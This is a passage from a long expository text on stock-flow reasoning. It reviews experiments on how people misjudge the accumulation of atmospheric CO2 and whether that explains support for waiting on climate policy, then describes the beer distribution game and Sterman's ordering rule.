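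However, participants made the same kind of error in all three formats, as Guy, Kashima and colleagues noted when they reviewed the experiment in *Comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub* (2013). They also noted that 70 per cent drew emissions staying at the current rate or increasing.

People's written explanations matched their drawings. Sterman and Booth Sweeney found pattern matching in 35 per cent of the explanations, where people had deliberately reasoned that emissions should follow the same course as CO2. Only 25 per cent showed any awareness of mass balance.

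Guy and colleagues thought the materials had made the task harder than necessary. The participants, who were new to climate science, had to deal with technical language and five graphs, although one graph held everything they needed. Graphs of past trends may also encourage people to extend or copy a shape. However, when Sterman and Booth Sweeney gave 68 mid-career managers a version without the historical graphs, 96 per cent violated mass balance in their answers. Removing the graphs clearly did not make the problem easy, but the managers may have differed from the students in other ways, so the result does not prove that the graphs were harmless.

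### Why waiting can seem sensible

Sterman and Booth Sweeney were interested in more than whether students could draw a graph. Many people said that climate change was a serious risk and yet opposed expensive measures against it. In a 2007 survey, 54 per cent of American respondents wanted to "wait and see" or "go slow" on cutting emissions, and larger majorities did in Russia, China and India. The researchers thought that poor understanding of accumulation might explain this. Their argument runs as follows:

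1. People who want to wait expect that, if climate change proves harmful, governments can cut emissions then.
2. That is a reasonable plan only if the cuts would work soon after governments made them.
3. They would work soon if CO2 rose and fell with emissions, as the correlation heuristic implies.
4. Even well-educated students mostly reasoned in this way, after reading a text that explained accumulation.
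5. Low public support for cutting emissions may therefore come from a mistake about how the climate works, and not from indifference to the future or doubts about the harm.

In everyday life, people can often wait for something to happen before responding to it. Sterman's example is a kettle, which whistles almost as soon as the water boils and stops boiling soon after someone takes it off the heat. The climate, by contrast, has delays at every stage. A new law takes time to reduce emissions, lower emissions take time to affect the concentration of CO2, and temperatures, ice sheets and sea levels respond later still. By the time the damage is obvious, much more of it is already on the way.

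Engineers describe the speed of a simple system by its time constant, τ. After a change, the share of the adjustment that is complete by time t is

1 − e^(−t/τ)

A system with a time constant of one year is 95 per cent of the way to its new level after three years, while one with a time constant of fifty years is only 6 per cent of the way there. The climate has several long delays, and some changes, such as the extinction of a species, are irreversible. Someone who waits for proof of harm before acting is treating the climate as though it had a single, short time constant.

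Sterman also argued that public confusion matters even if experts understand the science. The Manhattan Project could build an atomic bomb in secret, but reducing emissions depends on what billions of people buy and which laws they will support. *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, a study in which groups did better than individuals on the CO2 task, similarly argues that both policymakers and voters need to understand the system.

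The argument is weakest where it moves from the drawings to policy, because the experiment did not measure what the students thought governments should do. A student might have drawn emissions levelling off at twice the rate of removal and still supported a carbon tax, or drawn the lines perfectly and opposed one.

It is also unclear which way the mistake would push people. Someone who believes that a small cut in emissions would stabilise the climate may feel no urgency, as Sterman and Booth Sweeney suppose. But the same person might support a small cut because it seems cheap and effective, then become discouraged on learning how much larger it would have to be.

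People may also have reasons to wait that involve no mistake about accumulation. One is discounting, or giving less weight to costs and benefits the further off they are. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, $100 of damage in fifty years is equivalent to about $9 today, and at 1 per cent it is equivalent to about $61. Two people who agree about how CO2 builds up can therefore disagree about how much to spend on preventing it.

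Cost is another reason, because people who pay more for petrol do so now, while the benefit is spread over the whole world and later generations. Political loyalty matters too, since people may take their view of climate policy from their party without thinking about stocks. Researchers have to measure both understanding of accumulation and policy views in the same people to find out whether misunderstanding accumulation has an effect of its own.

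### Understanding and support in the same people

Guy and colleagues ran two experiments in Australia. They told participants that human activity was putting about 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon a year into the atmosphere and that 3.1 billion were coming out, then asked what rate of emissions would stabilise CO2 by 2030. The correct answer is 3.1 billion. Participants also chose one of three statements from a national opinion poll. "Act now" meant starting to take steps even at significant cost, "wait and see" meant dealing with a gradual problem gradually, through low-cost steps, and "go slow" meant avoiding significant costs until it was certain that climate change was a problem.

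The first experiment involved 100 university students. The answers of those who wanted to act now averaged 5.17 billion tonnes, and the answers of those who preferred to wait and see averaged 5.10 billion. Both averages were about 2 billion tonnes too high. If misunderstanding accumulation were the main reason for wanting to wait, those who wanted to act should have been closer to the right answer.

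With so few students, the experiment could have missed a real difference of up to about a billion tonnes in either direction. But the second experiment, with 335 members of the public, also found no significant difference between people with different policy preferences.

Hardly anyone in either experiment gave the exact answer, so these comparisons cannot show what a population that understood accumulation would want. But a great many people support costly action without understanding accumulation, so misunderstanding it is not enough to make someone favour waiting.

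Guy and colleagues had also given half of the participants a text comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub. Among the students, 81 per cent of those who read it wanted to act now, compared with 52 per cent of the others. But the students who wanted action were no better at the task, so Guy and colleagues concluded that something about the text other than its explanation of accumulation had probably persuaded them. The difference is therefore weaker evidence for Sterman and Booth Sweeney's view than it first appears.

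The text contained some possible explanations. It included a story about a chemical accident in which a bath of contaminated water nearly overflowed, and it described how trapped heat was warming the planet. Either could have alarmed a reader who had learned nothing about flows.

The effect also did not extend to the general public. Among university-educated participants, support for acting now was 63 per cent with the text and 55 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 37 participants who had not finished school, support was 12 per cent with the text and 35 per cent without it. That difference was statistically significant, but with so few people it is weak evidence that the text reduced support.

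### How long people think CO2 lasts

A person can understand mass balance and still misjudge how quickly carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere. Dryden, Morgan and colleagues (2018) studied this mistake in *Public Perceptions of How Long Air Pollution and Carbon Dioxide Remain*. They surveyed 119 people by post in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, and 1,013 people across the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

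Respondents had to imagine that the world's modern factories, transport and power plants all stopped emitting CO2 that day, and say how long the amount in the air would take to return to its level before those sources existed. The answers ranged from "hours to days" to "never". Respondents also answered the same question about common air pollution, such as smog and fine particles.

Common air pollution clears within hours or days, but much of the CO2 stays for hundreds of years. Yet 72 per cent of the postal respondents and 71 per cent of those online gave the same answer when asked how long each stays in the air. The typical answer was decades.

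This belief could easily encourage people to wait, because waiting worked for air pollution. Cities let smog become serious, reduced emissions and soon had cleaner air. Roughly a quarter of respondents thought of any serious changes in the climate that "we'll be able to stop them in the future when they happen". Sterman and Booth Sweeney had attributed very similar reasoning to the public.

But 81 per cent of the postal respondents agreed that the only way to avoid serious changes in future was to act now. Dryden and colleagues used a regression, which separates the influence of several factors, to see who agreed. In their simplest model, which covered 103 people, the odds of agreeing were 7.7 times as high for Democrats as for others. Beliefs about how long CO2 and air pollution stay in the atmosphere were not significantly related to agreement.

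The estimate for those beliefs was very imprecise. The odds ratio was 1.20 (1 would mean no relationship), but the data were compatible with anything from 0.44 to 3.27. The belief might therefore have more than halved the odds of wanting action, or more than tripled them. A survey of this size, in which most people gave the same answer about acting now, could not detect a moderate effect.

A second model included what Dryden and colleagues call "indiscriminate green beliefs". These were the mistaken beliefs that nuclear power and aerosol spray cans are significant causes of climate change, and the belief that renewable energy could reliably meet American demand for electricity. Among Republicans, the estimated probability of wanting action now was 98 per cent for those with at least one of these beliefs and 17 per cent for those with none. Only 11 Republicans had none, so the exact figures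 are unreliable. Still, the pattern suggests that support for action often reflects a general sympathy with environmental causes, and that people can support it while holding quite inaccurate ideas about the climate.

Dryden and colleagues were not surprised, since earlier research had seldom found lack of knowledge to be the main reason people oppose a policy. They make a more modest case for teaching people how long CO2 lasts, because climate policy has to continue for decades and voters who understand why may choose better between policies and be more willing to stick with them. A one-time survey cannot test that. Sterner (2018), in *Climate Change*, also reports from research in Sweden that people can strongly support climate policy without being able to solve typical CO2 tasks.

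### Larger surveys and experiments with information

Several larger surveys have asked what would happen if the world halved its emissions. In undated figures from Gapminder's *Survey Results*, 26 per cent of people thought that halving net CO2 emissions would lower the average global temperature, 41 per cent thought it would keep the temperature the same, and 33 per cent correctly said that the temperature would keep increasing. Random guessing among the three answers would also give about 33 per cent correct.

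The largest study, *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), surveyed about 40,000 people in 20 countries. About half of respondents in high-income countries, and more than two-thirds in middle-income countries, thought that halving greenhouse gas emissions would be enough to stop global warming. Seventy per cent of Germans rejected the idea, the highest share of any country, compared with only 13 per cent of Indonesians. The samples in middle-income countries overrepresented educated people in cities, so the wider population may well be less informed than these figures suggest.

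Questions about halving emissions test more than an understanding of mass balance, though. Someone who had mastered the MIT task would know that emissions were about twice removal, and might reasonably conclude that halving them would bring the two into balance. It would do so briefly, but to see why warming would continue, a person also has to know that natural uptake slows once CO2 stops rising and that temperature lags behind concentration. Some wrong answers may therefore come from people who understand accumulation but not these details, and some right answers from people who assume that partial cuts are never enough.

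In nearly every country that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues surveyed, at least three-quarters of respondents called climate change an important problem and said that their country should fight it, but they disagreed about how. The researchers asked about policies such as a ban on cars with combustion engines, a green infrastructure programme, and a carbon tax with the revenue returned to households in cash. They also built an index of each person's knowledge of climate change, and found that it did not correlate significantly with support for these policies.

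People were, however, more likely to favour a policy if they thought it would reduce emissions, if they thought it would be fair to poorer households, and if they did not expect their own household to lose from it. These results fit the explanation based on cost better than the one based on accumulation. They do not rule out a separate effect of understanding accumulation, because the knowledge index combined the question about halving emissions with many others, such as whether methane is a greenhouse gas and whether beef causes more emissions than chicken.

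The same study included an experiment, which gives better evidence about cause and effect. Some respondents, chosen at random, watched a video about the effects of climate change in their own country. Others watched one that explained how the three policies work, what they would do to emissions and who would gain or lose. The policy video increased support for the policies. The climate video made people more willing to sign a petition or donate money, but did little to change their views on policy. The experiment shows that some kinds of information can change people's minds, but neither video taught people about accumulation, so it doesn't show whether a lesson on that would.

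One experiment did find that people acted more cautiously when they knew how emissions lead to warming, although they were playing a game rather than choosing real policies. In *Causal knowledge promotes behavioral self-regulation* (Sewell, Rayner and colleagues, 2017), each participant set yearly growth targets for a simulated economy and tried to at least double its size by the end. Growth produced emissions, which accumulated as CO2, and the resulting warming gradually held growth back. High targets produced growth at first, but by the time the damage became visible, it could be too late for any target to make the economy grow.

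The researchers told some participants how economic activity, CO2 and warming were connected. These participants came close to the best possible strategy and avoided dangerous warming, and the benefit lasted for more than two hundred decisions. Knowing about the danger in advance helped them avoid a wait-and-see approach that would have failed.

The game removes most of the rival explanations for waiting. Players who held back early got the benefit later in the same session, so they had no future generations to discount and no other country to leave the harm to. They also had no party line on growth targets to follow. People who knew about the delayed harm therefore had good reason to act on it. A voter deciding on a fuel tax may understand the harm just as well and still decide that the tax is too expensive.

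## Experiments that change the wording, format or context

A student who draws carbon dioxide levelling off while emissions still exceed removal may not understand accumulation, or may understand it but not notice that the task calls for it. Cronin, Sterman and their colleagues mainly concluded that many well-educated adults lack a working idea of accumulation. Other researchers have argued that most people have the idea, but that the graphs and wording of the tasks keep them from using it. A better-worded report might be enough if people already understand accumulation, but otherwise somebody has to teach it to them.

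### Asking in words

In *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, Fischer and Degen (2012) made a strong case against the original tasks. They tested 277 students and members of the public in Heidelberg. Of these, 107 answered a multiple-choice question about a bathtub, a piggy bank or CO2, with no graph and few or no numbers.

In the bathtub question, someone has been filling a tub with a leaky drain for ten minutes and is happy with the water level. Participants chose whether the person should open the tap further, leave it as it is or close it a little to keep the water at that level. Ninety-eight per cent correctly chose to close it a little. In the piggy bank question, 90 per cent knew that more money must go in than out for the savings to grow. In the CO2 question, 70 per cent recognised that the amount in the air would keep rising after the cut in emissions it described.

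The CO2 result is the most impressive of the three, because someone relying on the correlation heuristic would expect CO2 to fall along with emissions. The bathtub result is less informative, since anyone who has run a bath knows that turning down the tap slows the rise, and people were not asked how far to turn it. In the MIT task on CO2, most people got the size of the cut wrong.

Fischer and Degen anticipated the objection that their questions were too easy. They replied that each had the same structure as the originals, with one stock, one inflow and one outflow. The answers to the bathtub question mentioned only the tap, so people had to compare the flow from the tap with the flow down the drain.

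However, everyone had just answered three simpler questions about the same story, on what happens to the stock when the inflow is larger than, smaller than or equal to the outflow. Nearly everyone got these right, and Fischer and Degen left them out of the scores. Answering them rehearsed the rule needed for the scored question, so the high scores are good evidence that most people can use the rule when it is fresh in their minds, but weaker evidence that they would think of it unprompted.

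Removing the graph doesn't guarantee correct answers either. Gapminder's question about halving emissions was also in words, and people did no better than chance, though the question tested more than their understanding of accumulation.

### What drawing adds

The same 107 people also did two tasks that combined words with drawing, one about CO2 and one about children on a playground. They first saw a graph of the inflow and outflow, and 97 per cent could tell which was larger. 83 per cent correctly said what would happen to the stock, and 89 per cent could say how the flows would have to compare for the stock to fall in the CO2 task or hold steady in the playground task. Only 57 per cent could then draw the answer they had just given.

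Nearly all the difficulty was in drawing the flows for a steady stock. For the falling stock, 79 per cent correctly drew emissions below absorption. For the steady stock, only 35 per cent drew the inflow and outflow as equal, and 22 per cent of participants drew them as separate parallel lines. Some of them may have known that the flows should be equal and kept the lines apart to make both visible.

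Some of the MIT students who drew a gap between emissions and removal may therefore have understood more than their drawings showed. But drawing can't explain most of the failures, since the same error appeared in formats that required no drawing.

Kurt Stocker and Joachim Funke later explained the advantage of words over graphs using force dynamics, a linguistic theory of how people picture opposing forces. On their account, people think of a stock as something that one force raises and another lowers. A sentence about water running in and draining out conveys this opposition directly. A coordinate graph shows both flows as lines above the same axis, so the reader has to work out which raises the stock and which lowers it. Fischer and Degen's results fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that people have little practice drawing graphs.

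*Does Modification of Representation Format Affect Stock–Flow Thinking?* (2013) tested teaching pictures that showed each flow as a quantity per unit of time, to make it easier to see how flows add up to a stock. People did better with these pictures, which suggests that they have trouble with abstract line graphs more than with pictures in general.

### Supplying the starting number

Fischer and Degen gave another 30 people the twelve-minute shop task as text. Half of them also learned that 32 people were in the shop at the start. People don't need this number to work out in which minute the shop was fullest or emptiest, but 12 of the 15 who had it answered correctly, compared with 6 of the 15 who didn't. The groups were small, and the difference falls just short of significance in an exact test.

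If the effect is real, the original task may have understated people's ability to accumulate. Someone who starts with 32, adds the 9 who enter, subtracts the 8 who leave and carries 33 into the next minute is accumulating correctly. Without a starting number, the same person may think the sum is impossible. That would also explain why so many people answered "can't be determined" when Cronin and colleagues gave them a table.

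Fischer and Degen interpreted their result differently. They thought the starting number gave people something to calculate with but did not help them see the structure of the problem. But to calculate a correct running total, people have to know that those who came in earlier are still there. In the warm-up described earlier, the shop started empty, so the students had a starting number of zero, and those who wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 still left out the people who had already come in.

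The graph version of this experiment is harder to interpret. Its 140 participants saw how a stock changed over time and had to draw the flows that would produce that change. The share of correct drawings rose from 16 per cent to 40 per cent when the graph included the starting stock and a full line for each flow. But the version with the least information was about members of a club, while the one with the most was about nuts collected by a squirrel. The numbers on the axes also differed. These differences may account for some of the improvement.

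Fischer and Degen expected people to do better with a graph in which the stock rose while the inflow was falling, which they regarded as a strong hint not to match the two patterns. But about 16 per cent of the people who saw this graph answered correctly, compared with 17 per cent of those who saw the stock and the inflow rise together. This supports the view of Cronin and colleagues that people use the correlation heuristic even when nothing in the graph encourages it.

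### Knowing a principle and knowing when to use it

Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing how and knowing when*, proposed an explanation that lies between the two sides. They distinguished declarative knowledge (what a principle says, in this case mass balance), procedural knowledge (how to apply it) and conditional knowledge (when to apply it). Somebody could have the first two and still fail the MIT task, because nothing in the task indicates that it is about inflows and outflows being equal.

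The participants were 214 people from 49 countries taking a free online course on sustainability from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Most had university degrees. In the main task, they saw a graph in which CO2 rose by about 10 per cent and levelled off in 2050. They then chose which of four graphs showed the emissions and uptake that would produce this, or answered "I don't know". In the correct graph, emissions fall until they meet uptake, and the two then decline together.

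Only 21 per cent chose the correct graph, slightly below the 25 per cent expected if everyone had picked one of the four at random, so a wrong answer was evidently attracting them. On the second attempt, described below, about 45 per cent chose the graph in which emissions level off well above uptake, as the correlation heuristic predicts.

Sterner and colleagues then randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group had to say how emissions and uptake must relate for CO2 to stabilise. Another answered the equivalent question about water in a tub. The third read an explanation that compared the atmosphere to a bathtub. Everyone then repeated the main task, without learning whether any of their earlier answers were right.

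| Group | Main task, first attempt | In between | Main task, second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about CO2 (74 people) | 26% | 54% correct | 24% |
| Question about a tub (77) | 17% | 70% correct | 29% |
| Explanation to read (63) | 22% | no question | 30% |
| Everyone (214) | 21% | 62% of those asked | 28% |

The overall rise from 21 to 28 per cent was not statistically significant (p = 0.14; a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in seven). Sterner and colleagues used a test for comparing two separate groups, although the same people made both attempts. This choice could have hidden a small real improvement, but most people still failed on the second attempt.

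In the table's two groups that answered a question, about 94 people picked the statement that the inflow must fall to the level of the outflow and stay equal to it. Only about 40 people in those groups then chose the graph that showed this. So at least 54 of the 94 identified the principle but failed to apply it shortly afterwards.

This is the best evidence that many people who fail the standard task know the principle, but it probably overstates how many. The correct statement was on the screen, so participants only had to recognise it, and anyone guessing among the four statements had a one-in-four chance of picking it. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, about 39 per cent knew it for CO2 and 60 per cent for the tub.

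The score of the group that read the explanation rose only from 22 to 30 per cent, which is some evidence that not having been told the principle wasn't the only reason people failed. But participants only had to confirm that they had studied the explanation, so some may have skimmed it.

#### How people explained their answers

Sterner and colleagues also asked people why they had kept or changed their answer to the main task. About 23 per cent of the explanations correctly said that emissions must equal uptake. Another 26 per cent matched patterns or relied on the word "stabilise". One of these read, "If CO2 stabilizes then everything stabilizes." About a quarter were too brief or unclear to classify.

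Another 7.5 per cent thought CO2 would stay steady if the gap between emissions and uptake stayed constant. Cronin and Gonzalez had described this mistake, which was much less common here than pattern matching.

Another 7.5 per cent made almost the opposite mistake, which Sterner and colleagues call historic debt balancing. They reasoned that emissions had exceeded uptake for a century, so nature would have to remove the whole excess before CO2 could stabilise. Removing it all would return CO2 to its pre-industrial level, but the task only required CO2 to stop rising. They account for accumulation but overestimate the cut in emissions needed, so their mistake gives them no reason to delay action.

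Finally, 17 per cent in effect answered a different question. They wrote about population growth, deforestation or other facts about the climate, and predicted what would happen or said what should happen. Their knowledge of the climate seems to have distracted them, whereas earlier researchers had wondered whether people did badly because they knew too little about it.

In follow-up work with university students, Sterner found further obstacles, especially in understanding how uptake depends on past and future emissions. A person might therefore know that emissions and uptake must become equal and still be unsure where to draw uptake.

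The study could not test whether understanding accumulation affects people's views on policy. Before the course, 167 of the participants answered a question about climate policy, and 93 per cent of them wanted strong action to reduce emissions immediately, so there was too little disagreement to compare with the task scores. Sterner's finding about policy support, mentioned in the previous section, comes from the same group.

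### Graphs or missing cues?

Fischer, Degen and Funke again reported good results with verbal questions in *Improving stock-flow reasoning with verbal formats* (2015), and attributed them to the absence of graphs. Sterner and colleagues suspect instead that people did well because the questions directed them to the knowledge they needed.

But the experiment by Sterner and colleagues has the same ambiguity. The answers to their main task were graphs, while the answers to their direct questions were sentences. Scores might have risen because the questions mentioned the relationship between the flows, because the answers were in words, or both. Comparing results from several experiments gives a rough idea of how much each change contributes.

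| Task | Answer in | Question mentions how the flows compare? | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Degen: flows for a club's membership | Drawing | No | 16% |
| Sterner and colleagues: flows for steady CO2 | Choice of graph | No | 21% |
| Fischer and Degen: fullest or emptiest minute in a shop, no starting number | Words | No | 40% |
| Fischer and Degen: flows for a steady number of children | Drawing | Yes, just before | 35% |
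| Sterner and colleagues: flows for steady CO2 | Words | Yes | 54% |
| Fischer and Degen: flows for a steady or falling stock | Words | Yes | 89% |

These results come from different people doing somewhat different tasks, so small differences in scores are not meaningful, but neither explanation seems sufficient alone. People who answered in words, without a cue to compare the flows, did better than those who had to produce or choose a graph, but most still failed. People who had just stated the relationship in words often could not draw it. Scores were highest when the question was in words and told people to compare the flows. A proper test would vary the format and the cue separately, for instance by including a reminder to compare the flows in half of the graph tasks and half of the written ones.

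### Stories about money

If people fail because they don't recognise that a problem involves accumulation, a more familiar story might help. Newell, Kary and colleagues (2013) tried this in *Managing our debt* with 75 undergraduates at the University of New South Wales. In the climate version, students saw CO2 rising and levelling off at the end of the century, with absorption fixed at 40 billion tonnes of carbon a decade, and had to complete the line for emissions. In the financial version, a person earning $40 a week had an interest-free debt that rose and levelled off at $950 in week 21, and students had to complete the line for spending.

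The two versions require the same calculation:

inflow = outflow + change in the stock

If the person earns $40 in a week and their debt grows by $30, they must have spent $70. When the debt stops growing, they must be spending the $40 they earn.

Thirteen of the 25 students given the debt version made the two lines meet, compared with 2 of the 25 given the climate version. A third group of 25 did the climate task with instructions to think of emissions as spending, and 7 succeeded. Newell and colleagues ran the three groups one after another over four months, so the students were not assigned at random. The difference between 13 and 2 is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 7 and 2 could be. The students told to think of emissions as spending did, however, also make somewhat more accurate estimates.

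After their next experiment, which changed the story from debt to managing savings, the researchers concluded that the earlier improvement had been a lucky coincidence and that debt had not given people a better understanding of stocks and flows. The debt result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that people understand accumulation and need only the right setting to use it.

A likely explanation is that people already have a rule for debt, which is to stop spending more than they earn. Following this rule happens to produce the correct line in the debt task. People have no similar rule for savings that would make them close the gap between income and spending, because most are glad to see their savings grow. A person can therefore get the debt task right by being prudent about money, without thinking about accumulation.

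### Stories from people's own field

*Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure* (Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter, 2010) tested whether professional training helps. Doctors have to track accumulation, for example when a patient who can't drink receives fluid through a drip. In the experiment, 180 medical students and 180 other students each received the original graph from the shop task with one of six stories, four medical and two general. The table shows how many people identified when the stock was largest.

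| Stock | What the two lines showed | Medical students | Other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a shop | People entering and leaving | 69% | 27% |
| Body weight | Energy consumed and used | 47% | 30% |
| Body fluid | Fluid from a drip, and urine | 33% | 3% |
| Bone | Activity of the cells that build and break down bone | 14% | 13% |
| Body temperature | Attempts to stay warm and to cool down | 7% | 3% |
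| Blood glucose | Production of the hormones glucagon and insulin | 6% | 0% |

Overall, 29 per cent of the medical students were right, against 13 per cent of the others. But their training doesn't seem to explain the advantage. They scored about 15 per cent on the four medical stories and about 57 per cent on the two general ones, and students further into their medical training did no better than beginners. The medical students also took the test online, while the others took it on paper in a student centre, so the overall gap may have had other causes.

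The large differences between stories are more informative, because the graph was always the same. In the three stories with the highest scores among medical students, the lines showed amounts of something that people or bodies take in and give out. In the other three, the lines showed an activity that influences the stock. For example, glucagon raises blood glucose and insulin lowers it, but neither hormone is a flow of glucose. A medical student who knew this would have good reason to doubt that they could simply subtract one line from the other.

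Some of the lowest scores may therefore reflect poorly chosen stories more than misunderstanding. Being able to see the lines as flows into and out of the stock seems to help, which is different from knowing the subject well. This fits the idea of conditional knowledge, though most of the non-medical students failed even in the shop story, where the flows were very clear.

The evidence from business and engineering is also mixed. Experience of production planning seems to have helped the Stuttgart business students with the factory task but not the shop task. At MIT, a technical degree made no consistent difference. Practice in a particular kind of calculation may help with similar ones, but a broadly relevant education often doesn't.

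### Recognising accumulation without a cue

Cronin and colleagues had already replaced the line graph with text and tables and found no improvement. Fischer and Degen reply that these versions were still full of numbers, which encouraged people to calculate instead of comparing the flows. They add that the questions used to check whether people could read the display were too easy, since anyone could answer them by finding the largest number. These are fair criticisms of the claim that format makes no difference, but they don't explain the errors in the warm-up, which involved only fives and tens.

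The two sides are also partly arguing about what counts as understanding. Fischer and Degen accept that people have severe difficulties if understanding means working out how a stock behaves from quantitative data, but maintain that people do understand if a correct answer in words is enough. Most of their participants knew that a stock rises when more comes in than goes out. Fewer people can keep track of the total over time, and many who know the rule don't think of using it when a graph shows a concentration or a trend.

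When people judge a real trend, failing to think of the rule is nearly as serious as not knowing it. News reports and official statistics seldom prompt readers to compare an inflow with an outflow, and they may show only the stock or only the flow. Spiller (2019) argues that people can reach different judgements about employment depending on whether they see the number of jobs or the change in that number, although each can be worked out from the other. Smith (2026) is investigating the same question for household finances, where people may see either their income or their bank balance.

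Sterner and colleagues open their paper with a 2017 *New York Times* headline, "Carbon in the atmosphere is rising, even as emissions stabilize". Mass balance explains the headline, but the reporter also asked why CO2 was rising faster than ever. Steady emissions alone can't explain that, because the yearly rise would stay the same unless removal had weakened or another source had grown. A reader who understood mass balance would still have to notice that the article contained two questions, one about the level of CO2 and one about how fast it was rising.

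## The beer distribution game

In the beer distribution game, players control a stock's inflow themselves, whereas in the paper tasks the experimenter chose the flows and participants worked out what the stock would do. Four people run a supply chain that takes beer from a factory to the public. Each manages one stock by placing an order for beer each week, but the beer takes several weeks to arrive.

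The game grew out of Forrester's pencil simulation of the General Electric appliance plants. *History of the Beer Game* (Martinez-Moyano, 2024) dates the first four-player board to 1961. Players of that version only had to keep their stock steady. A 1969 version added costs, and beer replaced generic goods in 1973. Sterman gave the game its current name in 1984, wrote a standard set of instructions, and then used it as an experiment. MIT still teaches with it, and MIT News describes executives playing it.

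### How Sterman ran it

The four players are a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Pennies on the board stand for cases of beer, paper slips carry the orders, and a deck of cards shows customer demand for each week.

Every week, each player takes in the beer that has arrived, reads the latest order from the next player down the chain, and ships as much as possible. Any shortfall becomes a backlog, which the player must supply later. The player then records the stock or backlog and decides how much to order, which is the only real decision each week.

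Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1.00. The team tries to keep its total cost as low as possible, which means holding little beer without running out.

Orders take time to reach the supplier, and shipments take time to come back. Sterman gives the minimum wait as three weeks in one passage and four in another. The wait is longer if the supplier has run out of beer. Only the factory has a constant delay, because it can brew any amount.

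The players are not allowed to discuss the game. Only the retailer sees what customers order, and everyone else sees only the orders from the next player down the chain, a week late. But all the players sit at the same board, so they can see how much beer the others have, and they keep a written record of their own stock and orders.

Each player starts with 12 cases, and 4 cases a week move through every part of the chain. For the first four weeks customers buy 4 cases a week while the players learn the routine. In week 5 demand rises to 8 without warning and stays there. Sterman told players that the game would last 50 weeks but stopped it after about 36, so that nobody would run down their stock before the end. Each player put in $1, and the team with the lowest costs won all the money.

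### What happened

For a study published in 1989, Sterman collected records from 48 games over four years. He discarded those with more than minor bookkeeping errors, which left 11 games and 44 players. The players were students at MIT's Sloan School of Management, executives on short courses, and senior executives of a large computer firm.

The average team spent $2,028, about ten times the $204 that a computer spent when it played all four roles. The table gives averages over the 11 games.

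| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | – | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |
| Cost in the computer benchmark | – | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 |
| Highest weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Week of highest order | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |
| Largest backlog (cases) | – | 25 | 46 | 45 | 23 |
| Largest stock (cases) | – | 20 | 41 | 49 | 50 |

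Nearly every game followed the same course. The retailer's stock fell first, so the retailer ordered more. That drained the wholesaler's stock, then the distributor's, then the factory's, and each player ordered more as their own stock fell. Backlogs were largest between weeks 20 and 22. Then the beer they had ordered arrived, stocks rose far above the original 12 cases, and players cut their orders sharply.

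Customer demand rose by 4 cases a week, but factory orders rose seven times as much, from 4 to an average peak of 32. Researchers call this the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow from the customer back to the factory.

Sterman gives the average period of the swings as 21 weeks. This figure appears to be based on how long stocks took to return to their starting level, which averaged 24 weeks for retailers and 16 for factories. A 36-week game is too short to show several full cycles, so the pattern is better described as one large boom and bust than as a regular cycle.

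Some of this was unavoidable because the players, like the widget factory described earlier, had to order more than they sold for a while to rebuild their stocks. Sterman shows that the peak must also come later than the change in demand. But the repeated overshooting in both directions was avoidable, and no change in customer demand after week 5 caused it.

Sterman discarded more than three-quarters of the games because the teams' records were not accurate enough, which suggests that many players found the mechanics confusing. He found that the games with the wildest swings and highest costs were slightly more likely to contain errors, so the 11 that remained probably slightly overstate how well people played. The players in those 11 games may still have done badly partly because they had so much to keep track of, and we can't tell from the costs alone whether the cause was that or a misunderstanding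 of delay.

### The ordering rule

To find out what went wrong, Sterman wrote down a simple rule that players might be following and tested how well it matched their orders. The rule is a form of what Tversky and Kahneman called anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from a familiar number and adjust it up or down. In the game, players start from the demand they expect. Ordering that amount replaces the beer they ship, and they then make two adjustments.

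Players should adjust their orders for both their stock and their supply line, which is the beer they have ordered but not yet received. A player who wants 12 cases and has 4 orders some fraction of the missing 8 on top of expected demand. A player who has more beer on order than necessary should order less.

Write S* for the stock the player wants, SL* for the supply line the player wants, α for the fraction of the stock gap ordered each week, and γ for the fraction of the supply line gap. Then:

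order = max(0, expected demand + α(S* − stock) + γ(SL* − supply line))

The "max" keeps orders from going below zero, because players can't send beer back. A backlog counts as negative stock, so owing 10 cases enters the formula as −10.

The formula becomes simpler if the response to the supply line is expressed as a share of the response to the stock. Let β = γ/α, and combine the two targets into a single one, S′ = S* + β × SL*. Taking α outside the brackets gives:

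**order = max(0, expected demand + α(S′ − stock − β × supply line))**

The parameter α is the fraction of the gap that a player tries to close with one order, so a higher α means a more aggressive response. The parameter β is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account. At β = 1, the player counts a case on its way as much as a case on the shelf. At β = 0, the player ignores each order until the beer arrives, like the hungry diner described earlier.

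S′ is the total the player is aiming for. It equals the desired stock if the player ignores the supply line (β = 0), and also includes the beer that should be on its way if the player counts the whole supply line (β = 1).

Expected demand has its own parameter, θ, which governs how quickly a player revises a forecast:

new forecast = θ × latest order received + (1 − θ) × old forecast

A player with θ = 0.36 who expects an order for 4 cases and receives one for 8 would next expect 5.44. The forecast never changes if θ = 0 and always equals the latest order if θ = 1.

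A player who has run out of stock feels pressure to order more than usual, and the rule describes how strong that pressure is. Sterman did not assume that players did this arithmetic during the game.

### One shop, week by week

The effect of β is easiest to see in one shop with a reliable supplier. Suppose a shopkeeper starts with 12 cases, and each order arrives three weeks after she places it. Customers buy 8 cases a week from week 1 onwards, but she had been ordering 4 a week, so only 4 arrive in each of the first three weeks. She knows that demand is now 8, and she orders half of any gap each week (α = 0.5).

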